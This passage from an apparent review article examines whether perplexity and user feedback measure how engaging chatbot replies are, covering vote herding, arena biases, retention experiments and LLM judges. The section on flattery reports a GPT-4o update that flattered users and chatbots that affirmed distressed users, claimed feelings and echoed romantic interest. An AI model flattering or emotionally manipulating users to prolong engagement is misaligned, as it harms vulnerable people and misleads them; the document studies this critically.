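A correlation near zero doesn't rule out an inverted U, with votes peaking at a middling perplexity. How much of such a relation a correlation reveals depends on where the peak lies. Let x be a reply's log-perplexity, measured in standard deviations from the average reply, and suppose that votes follow −(x − m)², so that replies with x = m do best. If x is normally distributed, the Pearson correlation between x and votes is

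r = 2m / √(2 + 4m²)

| Peak's distance from the average reply, m | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.94 |

When the peak is at the average, gains on one side exactly cancel losses on the other, so the correlation and the rank correlation are both 0. When the peak is two standard deviations away, nearly all replies lie on one side of it, and the relation looks like a steady trend. Real votes also depend on many other things, which lowers these correlations. If perplexity explained 10 per cent of the variation in votes and the peak were half a standard deviation from the average (m = 0.5), the correlation would be about 0.18, which a test on 5,000 pairs would easily detect. An inverted U could therefore explain the Reddit result only if it were very weak or its peak were close to the average comment.

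Researchers could check this with the existing pairs. They would fit a Bradley-Terry model in which the log-odds that reply 1 beats reply 2 are

b₁(x₁ − x₂) + b₂(x₁² − x₂²)

An inverted U requires b₂ to be negative and the peak, at −b₁/(2b₂), to fall well within the range of real replies. A curve that merely levels off can also produce a negative b₂, so researchers should confirm that replies beyond the peak do worse. If the fitted curve predicted new pairs no better than chance, an inverted U would be unlikely to explain why perplexity fails.

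Nobody appears to have fitted such curves to Reddit votes, but Sui fitted them to stories from the *New Yorker* and other collections, using 28 language models to measure surprise. More surprising sentences had slightly higher quality scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 for human writing and 0.11 for machine writing. For human writing, 34 per cent of the combinations of model and collection showed a significant inverted U. Its peak was on average 1.98 standard deviations above the mean surprise, and adding the curve explained less than 1 per cent more of the variation in quality scores.

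Sui concludes that uncertainty "strongly correlates with writing quality", but correlations of about 0.1 are weak. The method may partly explain this, because each quality score covered a passage of 150 to 400 words, and the sentence was only a small part of it.

The turning points also lie in very different places, so no single level of perplexity is best in both cases. Nearly all samples in the study by Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues were more surprising than the best ones, whereas on Sui's curves for human writing, nearly all sentences would be less surprising than the best ones. This may be because surprise in GPT-2's random samples often came from mistakes, while professional writers surprise readers on purpose.

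### Surprise and creativity

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this explanation. Twenty-six professional writers made 8,618 judgements of individual expressions in passages by people and by language models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed original. Saakyan and colleagues computed perplexity from how often word sequences occurred in the models' training text, not with a neural network.

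An increase of one standard deviation in log-perplexity nearly doubled the odds that a writer judged an expression creative. But the writers judged only 9 per cent of the quarter of expressions with the highest perplexity creative, and a quarter of all the expressions they judged creative had below-average perplexity. One of these was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses common words to describe an emotionally distant partner.

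Surprise had no detectable effect on whether an expression fitted its context when people wrote the text. For the open model OLMo-2, an increase in surprise of one standard deviation lowered the odds of fitting by 38 per cent, and for its predecessor OLMo by 16 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a similar tendency, but there was too little data to be sure. GPT-5, for example, described a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", which did not fit its context. These results help explain why likelihood predicted people's preferences among a weak model's summaries but did not predict them among Reddit comments, all of which people wrote.

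Readers' tastes may matter too. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people rated 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by current language models on 11 qualities. Perplexity under Llama 3 8B had weak negative correlations with almost all of these qualities, the strongest being −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. These readers slightly preferred predictable stories, but authorship may explain part of this. They rated the machine-written stories as more elaborate, and if those stories also had lower perplexity, elaboration and perplexity would correlate negatively even if predictability itself made no difference.

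These studies cover stories, so applying them to conversation is partly guesswork. Jokes probably benefit from surprise if the surprising words still fit. After telling a user that a cow had gone to Harvard, Meena said that horses go to "Hayvard", a pun that the researchers couldn't find in its training data. They picked this conversation as a good example and published no likelihoods for it, so it only illustrates the idea. Follow-up questions may not need surprise, since an ordinary "How does it work?" makes it easy for the other person to continue.

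Surprise usually hurts in factual answers. If a question has one correct answer, a good model gives that answer most of the probability, so an improbable answer is likely to be wrong. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues point out that when only a few words are plausible, the words with typical information content are also the most probable ones. They suggest that this is why beam search works well in machine translation but produces poor text in more open-ended tasks. Forums for jokes and forums for facts may therefore reward surprise differently, which could produce opposite effects that cancel out across Reddit.

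### After preference training

Training on human preferences could weaken the likelihood trap, because people rarely choose a repetitive loop over a sensible reply. We can calculate how consistent their choices must be from the earlier formula for the best distribution after training. In the phone-menu example, the repetitive continuation's log-probability was 63 higher than the reasonable one's. With β = 0.1, the reasonable continuation needs a score at least 6.3 higher to become the more probable of the two, so people would have to prefer it 99.8 per cent of the time, which they might well do.

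Blandness is harder to remove. If a bland reply's log-probability is 20 higher than a better reply's, people must prefer the better one 88 per cent of the time for training to reverse the ranking. Typicality bias would make that less likely. Both calculations assume perfect training, and real training corrects far fewer rankings.

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) argues that probability and quality are negatively related in models trained on human feedback, where quality means the reward model's score. The same formula shows how this can happen. In logarithms, it is

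log π*(r) = log π_ref(r) + s(r)/β − constant

Long replies sampled from the trained model tend to have similar log-probabilities under that model, just as most long sequences of coin flips do. If these log-probabilities are about equal, a reply with a higher score must have a lower log-probability under the base model. With β = 0.1, a score 0.5 higher means a log-probability 5 lower. So among an assistant's own replies, the ones that are more probable under the base model could be the worse ones. This doesn't tell us whether the assistant's single most probable reply is bad, and a reward model's score only estimates what people like.

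Sui's measurements suggest that current assistants write fairly predictable text. When measured with base models, the human sentences in *New Yorker* stories typically had 3.2 to 4.1 times the perplexity of the models' own continuations. With instruction-tuned versions, the ratio was between 3.2 and 8.8. Tuning hardly changed the ratio for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B but raised it for the other nine models tested in both versions, including Gemma 3 4B, where it rose from 3.9 to 8.8. The increase tended to be smaller in larger models. Kang and colleagues found almost no gap for base models in ordinary conversations, so part of the gap Sui found may be specific to literary fiction.

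Text can be predictable without falling into the likelihood trap, in which people rate a model's most probable text poorly. Most chatbots also sample their replies instead of searching for the most probable one. To find out whether the trap persists in current assistants, researchers would have to search for their most probable replies and ask people to rate them, as Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues did with GPT-2's continuations. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

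## Whether feedback measures engagement

Perplexity's failure to predict Reddit votes and follow-up comments is evidence against it only if those reactions reflect how engaging a reply is. Votes also depend on who saw the reply, what score it already had and how it appeared on the screen. Even without these distortions, people may upvote or respond to a reply that doesn't benefit them.

### How earlier votes affect later ones

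The best-known experiment on this kind of social influence used music. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the band and song names, while the others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split the second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. All counts started at zero, so the worlds could differ only through chance and people's reactions to the counts.

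In all eight worlds, downloads were spread less evenly across songs than in the group of people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were statistically significant (p < 0.01) and grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality still mattered, if measured by a song's share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

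*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, some of whom saw songs in an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The inversion didn't last for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral tested the same effect on written comments in a 2013 study. According to MIT News, they randomly altered the scores of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. One false upvote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25 per cent on average. False downvotes attracted further downvotes, but other readers more than offset these with extra upvotes. The herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers detected none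 in comments on economics, IT, general news or the site's "fun" section.

That site didn't sort comments by popularity, as the LessWrong post *Meta* points out, so the visible score alone must have influenced readers. On Reddit, position also matters. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes how Reddit displays the top 200 comments in the chosen ranking order, with each comment's points beside it. A few early votes can therefore make a comment look better and bring it more readers, as in the music experiment with the sorted list.

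These experiments show that herding happens, but they don't measure how much it distorts ordinary voting. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, tried to estimate this for articles on Reddit and on Hacker News, a technology forum. Stoddard used changes in vote counts over time to estimate how many votes each article would have received if the sites had shown every article to the same number of users without bias. Popularity matched this estimate better than the earlier experiments had led Stoddard to expect. This suggests that luck affects an article's popularity less than expected, but the study didn't cover comments. It also defined quality as what people would upvote under those unbiased conditions, so an article with a misleading headline could count as high quality.

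### What pairing comments removes

A reply's timing and the size of its thread affect its Reddit votes even without herding, so Gao and colleagues compared two replies only if they answered the same message and were posted within an hour of each other. Both replies in a pair have roughly the same potential audience, but one can still have a head start of up to an hour, and pairing does not stop readers from following earlier votes.

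They also required a clear lead in votes, but a big lead is weaker evidence of quality when people can see how others have voted. Suppose two equally good comments start with one vote each and receive 98 more between them. If every voter picks one at random, the final counts differ by 20 or more only 5 or 6 per cent of the time. If instead the chance of a comment getting the next vote equals its current share of the votes, every final split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, and the counts differ by 20 or more 81 per cent of the time. Real voters follow the crowd much less closely than this, judging by the 25 per cent effect on the news site.

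Random herding can't explain why perplexity failed, however. No model can predict luck from the text of a comment, yet DialogRPT ordered 68 per cent of the upvote pairs correctly. The votes must therefore depend considerably on the text, and forward perplexity captured none of that dependence. A bias related to the text would be more worrying. For example, if people who comment quickly tend to write obvious remarks, their head start would give probable replies extra votes. But that would make perplexity look better than it is, so it couldn't explain the poor result either.

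The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Chen, Malladi and colleagues used to test newer models, deals with the head start by including a pair only if the later comment has more votes. Suppose 1,000 people read an early comment and 50 upvote it, while 600 read a later comment and 40 upvote it. The early comment has more votes, but a larger share of the later comment's readers upvoted it (6.7 per cent against 5 per cent). The dataset leaves this pair out because the early comment's lead may come from its larger audience. If the later comment had received 60 votes, the dataset would include the pair and treat the later comment as better.

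This reasoning holds as long as the later comment had no more readers than the earlier one. It fails if a few early votes lifted the later comment to the top of the page. The rule may also select later comments that are less predictable than popular comments in general, because someone who repeats an obvious point is unlikely to overtake those who made it first. This could help explain why the more probable comment usually lost in the test pairs, but not why it usually won in the training pairs, which follow the same rule.

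### Signals from chatbot users

Chatbot conversations usually have no outside audience, so developers collect reactions from the user. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single reply and is easy to interpret, but most people never click either. In an arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for one. Using the same question for both models controls for context, and because the models are anonymous, voters can't be swayed by a brand name or an earlier score.

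*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena run by the French government that has collected more than 250,000 votes. According to the paper, the arena's rankings depend on what people ask, who the users are and who chooses to take part. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses conversations from the same site. Visitors cast a final vote in 36 per cent of these conversations and reacted to at least one message in 13 per cent.

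Conversation length and return visits can be measured for everyone because they require no clicks. Length is ambiguous, though. People may stop because they are bored or because they have their answer, and they may continue because they are interested or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them. Return visits are closer to what a company wants to know, but they take weeks to measure. They are also hard to attribute to particular replies because they reflect a person's whole experience of a product.

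Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested whether training on such behaviour brings people back. They worked on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. For each message, the chatbot produced several candidate replies, and a small feedback model chose one. The researchers trained three feedback models, each with a different definition of a good reply, and tested each on a separate group of new users. A fourth group used the chatbot without a feedback model. They followed all four groups for 30 days. The table shows the percentage change relative to the fourth group.

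| A reply counts as good if the user | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the conversation | +23.6 | −8.7 | +12.1 ± 4.4 |
| Doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6 | −7.9 | +24.7 ± 4.5 |
| Does both | +16.8 | −8.2 | +30.3 ± 4.5 |

The definition that lengthened conversations most raised return visits least, and one that barely lengthened them brought back about twice as many extra users as that one did. Conversation length and return visits are therefore different measures, even on an app whose developers had expected them to rise together. The paper's abstract says that an increase in conversation length of up to 70 per cent "translates to" the 30 per cent gain in retention, but conversations became only 17 per cent longer in the experiment that produced this gain.

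Combining both conditions gave the best retention, but its 5.6-point lead over the second definition is close to the uncertainty in either figure, so the second may work just as well alone.

Star ratings were less useful. Chai asked users to rate 5 per cent of replies, and 84 per cent of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. A feedback model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8 per cent, while one that predicted four stars had no clear effect (1.2 ± 2.5 per cent). Ratings seem to have helped mainly by identifying bad replies, and very high perplexity may identify them too.

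The Chai study is unusually direct evidence for feedback as a measure of engagement because it tracked what users did over a month, not just whether a model agreed with held-out labels. But it covers only one companionship app, its chatbot is weak by current standards, and no group of users received replies selected by perplexity.

### Delay, length and accuracy

Feedback can depend on more than the text itself, including how quickly the text appears. From March 2026, if a model on the French arena had already answered a question, the site randomly either generated a new answer or reused a stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored ones appeared in a fraction of a second. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. The same text won 57 per cent of these votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared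 almost instantly. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

When busy servers delayed answers that appeared gradually, votes didn't detectably change, but a doubling of the wait made people about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, which they otherwise did in 23 per cent of conversations. On Chai, an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent. A delay that affects both answers equally can't show up in votes. It can shorten conversations, though, so someone who looked only at conversation length might blame the text for a slow server.

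Delivery effects like these mostly add noise to a test of perplexity, because the same text can arrive quickly or slowly. Length and formatting are part of the text, so they can bias the test. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how much several features matter to voters, using about 128,000 comparisons from Arena, the largest site of this kind. A language model scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The win rates below are for a user with average tastes choosing between two answers that are otherwise equal.

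| Comparison | First answer wins (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57 |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73 |
| One standard deviation longer against average length | 60 |
| With a table against without | 54 |

Voters punish serious errors but care much less about smaller ones. The study estimates that an answer with an accuracy of 6 would win almost half of its comparisons with a perfect answer if it were one standard deviation longer, or roughly three times as long. Some of this preference for length may be reasonable, because a longer answer can cover more of what the user needs, and the accuracy score doesn't measure completeness. The accuracy scores are also imperfect. When the researchers grouped them into low, medium and high, a second model's scores matched the first's on about 81 per cent of answers.

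Preferences differ greatly between people. Although tables help on average, an estimated 42 per cent of users prefer an answer without one, and 46 per cent dislike emoji. About 16 per cent put no weight on accuracy. A feedback model trained on everyone's votes learns a compromise between these groups, which may suit few of them well.

In *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), users also gave higher ratings to sessions with longer replies. For four months, 40 people wrote to an AI diary companion and rated each session from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly varied how much of the earlier conversations the companion could draw on. With the most memory, it correctly answered 70 per cent of standard test questions about past conversations, compared with 20 per cent when it had only a summary, but users were no more satisfied. Differences in delay, which were only a second or two, had no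 detectable effect.

In this case, the ratings were arguably a better guide to the conversation than the memory test was. In sessions where users referred to something they had said before, ratings were about half a standard deviation higher if the reply used it. The version with the most memory often failed to do this, even when it could answer a direct question about the same facts. The ratings also had limits, since nine of the 40 people gave almost the same rating every time and the researchers had to leave them out of the analysis.

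### Flattery, romance and harm

A more basic problem, which cleaner measurements would not fix, is that people sometimes reward replies that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In early May, the company wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

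Before the full release, OpenAI had also tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Since OpenAI made several changes at once, it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The episode does show that two kinds of user feedback can be favourable while a model gets worse.

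Confident wording can mislead people in a similar way. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers looked for errors in answers that models had written in either a cautious or an assertive tone. They missed factual errors that the researchers caught in their own careful checks, especially in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Some of that correlation may be justified, because confidence is often warranted in a good answer.

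The most serious cases involve long conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The chatbots affirmed or flattered the user in more than 70 per cent of their messages, and in all but one person's logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied it was sentient.

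The researchers studied engagement by counting how many messages followed each message in the same conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

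A developer who counted replies as good whenever the user continued, as in Chai's first definition, could therefore train a chatbot to declare its love. However, Moore and colleagues found only a correlation, and the romantic messages may not have prolonged the conversations. People who are strongly attached to a chatbot may both say so and talk for longer. The study does show that a very long conversation can be a sign of trouble. But its 19 participants came forward because they had suffered harm, so it can't be used to estimate how common such harm is among people who have long conversations.

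### Correcting the signal

Despite these problems, feedback has an advantage over perplexity because it records how a person reacted to a particular reply. Developers can also correct for known distortions in feedback, and several recent studies have tried to.

The simplest way for an arena to correct for presentation is to display all answers in the same way, or to record how each one appeared and adjust for it. Length is harder to correct for, because an adjustment that removes the reward for padding can also remove the reward for useful detail.

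Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested a correction to feedback models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and asked three people which version of each answer was better. The feedback models' ratings differed from the majority's choice in 39.4 per cent of cases. After the models were trained on additional pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as worse, this fell to 32.5 per cent, and their overall score on a standard benchmark did not drop.

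That gain is modest, and the method removes only the errors that feedback models add to human judgement, not errors in the judgement itself. In this study people chose the flattering version about half the time, so a feedback model that matched them perfectly would do the same. To train a model to resist flattery, developers have to decide not to count some of the preferences people express.

A second approach is to combine several signals. On Chai, defining a good reply by two kinds of behaviour worked at least as well for retention as using either kind alone. Combining signals works best when they fail in different ways. OpenAI's thumbs data and its trial with users were probably both biased towards agreeable replies, so their agreement was less reassuring than it looked. A check by trained testers or a test for flattery would have been more independent.

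Developers can also learn individual users' tastes instead of averaging over everyone. In simulations based on their estimates from Arena, Fradkin and colleagues compared ways of choosing among answers from ten models. Choices based on the average user's tastes beat the best single model's answers 54 per cent of the time, and choices based on each user's own tastes beat them 65 per cent of the time. But the models chosen for individual users averaged 63 on benchmarks, compared with 70 for the best single model. Personalisation can therefore make feedback a better measure of what each person likes but a worse guide to what is correct.

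Longer-term outcomes are the most promising correction, because people have time to find out whether a reply was any good. Someone may upvote confident advice, then stop using the chatbot when the advice fails. Tracking return visits would detect that departure, but it would also count a user who returns out of dependence as a success. Researchers could also measure whether the user solved the original problem, or whether they still think a month later that the conversation was worth their time.

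No published study appears to have tested perplexity against outcomes of this kind. Chai's method would suit such a test, since its chatbot already chooses among several candidate replies. Researchers could select replies by reverse perplexity for one group of new users, by a feedback model for a second and at random for a third. After a month, they could compare how many people in each group had returned and ask those who had whether they were glad they did.

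## What likelihood can and cannot serve as a target for

Developers can use likelihood at every stage of building a chatbot, from training the base model to testing the finished product, but it is more reliable at some stages than others. It usually becomes less reliable when developers optimize heavily for it.

### Tracking a base model's progress

Held-out perplexity works best for comparing successive versions of one base model on the same text, where a drop means the model predicts that kind of text better. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a fixed set of 18,523 documents from the training of the open model OLMo 3. They include web pages, books, code and Reddit comments.

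Comparing different models is harder, because perplexity depends on how a model's tokeniser divides text. Suppose two models give the same 100-byte message the same probability, 10⁻²⁰, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25. Their perplexities are 10 and 6.3, although they predict the message equally well. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens removes this difference:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

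Both models then score 0.66. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, uses a single vocabulary for all models where possible and bits per byte otherwise.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is only partly independent of the tokeniser, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes it as independent. They considered untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary about the same probability. A larger vocabulary makes each token harder to guess but divides a text into fewer tokens, and these two effects don't cancel out. On English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Untrained models using two vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, built by different methods, differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

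Bits per byte therefore shows which combination of model and tokeniser predicts a text better, but not how much of the difference comes from learning. Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined 85 models with the same number of layers, trained on the same documents but with different tokenisers. Lower bits per byte went with higher scores on a mathematics benchmark, but the correlation was only −0.30, and on a grammar test it was 0.02. One reason for the weak correlations is that a model can save bits by predicting the form of an answer without getting better at choosing the right one. Because these models differed in little but their tokenisers, loss and capability could still be closely linked across models of very different strength.

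Perplexities on different test sets aren't comparable either. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of reference answers under the same small Qwen model and found 13.12 on one set of mathematics problems, 8.92 on another and 3.27 on written proofs. The proofs had lower perplexity because much of a long proof is easier to predict than a short numerical answer.

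Developers who choose training data to lower perplexity on one test set may improve the model only on similar text. They should set aside some text that they don't use to make these choices, and also test the model on real tasks.

### Filtering out incoherent replies

A very high perplexity can indicate a garbled reply, but a low perplexity doesn't mean that a reply is good. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo 2 13B scored several continuations of a text. It gave the lowest perplexities to a repetitive continuation and a very simply worded one, and the highest to a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound. A filter that accepted only low-perplexity text would have kept the repetitive continuation and discarded the unusual sentence.

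A perplexity cut-off is particularly likely to reject short replies that contain a rare word. In the earlier example, a rare surname raised a ten-token reply's perplexity from 10 to 25. The same surname would raise a five-token reply's perplexity to 63 but a 30-token reply's to only 14, so a cut-off of 50 would reject the short reply and accept the long one.

Developers should therefore set a loose likelihood cut-off that accounts for reply length, and use a separate check for repetition. People should also read a sample of the rejected replies, because users never see them and so can't complain if the filter removes good jokes along with the nonsense.

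### Ranking candidate replies

Among replies that make sense, selecting strongly for low forward perplexity favours bland text, and selecting strongly for low reverse perplexity favours copies of the message. Developers can still give both numbers to a feedback model and let it learn how to weight them. They should then check, on new pairs of replies to the same message, whether including these numbers makes the model more accurate.

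Another option is to use likelihood to produce candidates and something else to choose between them. Kang and colleagues tested this in "tandem" systems that simulate human users. A base model writes several possible next turns, and an instruction-tuned model selects one and leaves it unchanged. These systems had the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments. But the goal was to imitate people, and they did not test whether the same arrangement makes a chatbot more engaging.

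### Comparing finished chatbots

Perplexity on human text is a poor way to compare finished chatbots, because training on human preferences can raise it. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with their preference-trained versions. The preference-trained versions had higher perplexity across nine collections of text, including three of conversations with assistants, and still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection. But they had lower perplexity than the base models on text they had generated themselves.

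Perplexity on human answers can rise while users become happier. Suppose people answer a message in ten equally common ways, and users like one of them best. A base model that predicts people perfectly gives each answer a probability of 0.1. Preference training then raises the favourite to 0.91 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, so users get their favourite answer about nine times as often. If each answer is a single token, perplexity on human answers rises from 10 to 64, while perplexity on the model's own answers falls from 10 to 1.6.

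In this example, the model becomes overconfident about what people will say. Li and colleagues found that preference training also made the Llama 2 models they tested worse at ranking the possibilities. They had the models predict the last word of a passage and counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. Preference training raised the average from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

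Perplexity can also rise when models learn to solve problems. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the Qwen model by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Its success rate rose from 14.0 to 38.3 per cent, while the perplexity of the reference answers rose from 13.1 to 34.9. But a Llama model trained on the same problems improved from 10.1 to 28.6 per cent while its perplexity fell from 137 to 17.

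Neither study asked users which version they preferred. To compare finished chatbots, developers need blind human judgments of whole conversations and data on return visits. They should also check for variety, because in one preference-trained model the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of answers to the same prompt.

Perplexity remains a suitable measure for a simulated user, because the aim is to predict what people say. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained on users' messages predicted real users' turns better than instruction-tuned models did.

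### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

If developers rewarded a chatbot for giving its own replies high probability, it would probably learn to produce the repetitive text that people dislike. Several recent methods instead reward a model for giving high probability to a reference answer. The model first writes out its reasoning z about a question q. The training program then computes p(a | q, z), the probability that the model gives to the reference answer a after that reasoning. Reasoning that raises this probability earns a higher reward, so developers don't need a separate program to check answers.

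The methods differ in how they turn this probability into a reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the model's probability of writing the whole answer exactly. *RLPR* (2025) averages the individual token probabilities, because multiplying them made the reward too sensitive to small changes such as synonyms. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared both approaches with the log-probability.

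The choice between probability and log-probability matters most for long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.125, but a 200-token answer has one of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Raising each token's probability to 0.6 increases the long answer's log-probability by about 36, but its probability stays practically zero, so a model trained on probability learns almost nothing from the improvement.

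The table shows results for the Qwen model. The success rates are for answers built from the most probable token at each step.

| Training | Success on short mathematics answers (per cent) | Perplexity of short answers | Perplexity of long proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 13.12 | 3.27 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 38.3 | 34.85 | – |
| Reward for probability | 38.7 | 15.28 | 3.27 |
| Reward for log-probability | 37.9 | 1.80 | 2.77 |
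| Predicting the answer without reasoning | 11.5 | 2.14 | 2.77 |

On short answers, the likelihood rewards worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. But when the model sampled its answers at random, the log-probability reward led to a success rate of 25.8 per cent, compared with 38.6 for the correctness reward. On proofs, rewarding log-probability only matched ordinary training to predict the text, and the model's reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to about 5. The researchers judged the proofs only by perplexity, so these results don't show whether the model wrote better ones.

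Conversation has no single correct reply, so rewarding the likelihood of one person's reply teaches a model to imitate people. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tried this in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, using everyday conversations and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared it with rewards from a second language model, which judged how closely a reply matched the real one in meaning and information. Two people then compared 100 replies from each trained model with the real human replies, without knowing which was which.

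| Training | Average log-probability of the human reply | Wins against the human reply (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5 |
| Predicting the human reply | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Likelihood reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75 |
| Judge's reward, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0 |

Both kinds of likelihood training produced replies that people found about as good as human ones, and the difference between the two is too small to be meaningful with 100 replies. Training on the judge's rewards produced long, overly accommodating replies. But the judge was as small as the model it was training, and it scored how similar each reply was to a single reference reply, not how much people would like it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that likelihood is a better target than a good feedback model.

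Imitation also limits how good a model's replies can get. A model that wrote exactly as people do would win only half of its comparisons with human replies, while training with a feedback model could lead it to write the kinds of replies people like best. Reference likelihood is therefore a good target for learning to converse and for questions with short, known answers, but developers need feedback on the new replies a model writes to go beyond the average human reply.

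### How likelihood returns through LLM judges

Developers who stop using perplexity often ask a large language model (LLM) to judge replies instead, but the judge may itself favour text that it assigns a high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had compared replies by two models. They showed eight LLM judges the same pairs in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second reply.

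For six of the judges, the researchers could also compute each reply's perplexity under the judge model. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each reply. Four of the six judges favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and this tendency was about as strong whether or not the judge had written one of the replies. In a follow-up test, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did.

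Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that judges favour their own replies because those replies have low perplexity. GPT-4 had the strongest bias towards its own replies. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed 94.5 per cent of the time, but when they preferred the other reply, it agreed only 42.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4's perplexities weren't available, however, so the explanation remains untested for that model. Length may also contribute to the bias, since *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers even when they are no better.

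In *Fairness or Fluency?* (January 2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether perplexity also explains why judges favour some languages. They used exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language, and were told to ignore the language. Most judges favoured the English answers.

When the judge M-Prometheus-14B compared English and Chinese answers, its preference correlated at about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity. Perplexity therefore accounted for only about 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference. Adding language to the regression explained considerably more of the variation for Yoruba but little more for Chinese. Zhou and colleagues caution that their perplexity figures contain noise, partly because GPT-4.1 had to rewrite the answers in the judge's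 style. That noise could make language look more important than it is.

LLM judges can make a likelihood-based metric look better than it is. If researchers test the metric against a judge's choices, the two may agree partly because both rank predictable text higher. Training a chatbot on the judge's choices could also reward predictability, even though perplexity is not part of the training objective.

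Using a different model as the judge may not solve this, because models trained on similar text tend to assign high probability to the same replies. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by comparing a judge's scores with those of three other language models, which could have the same weakness. A safer check is to collect human choices for some of the pairs. If the judge mostly picks the reply with lower perplexity when it disagrees with people, developers should not use it in place of human judgments.

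### A reporting template for new metrics

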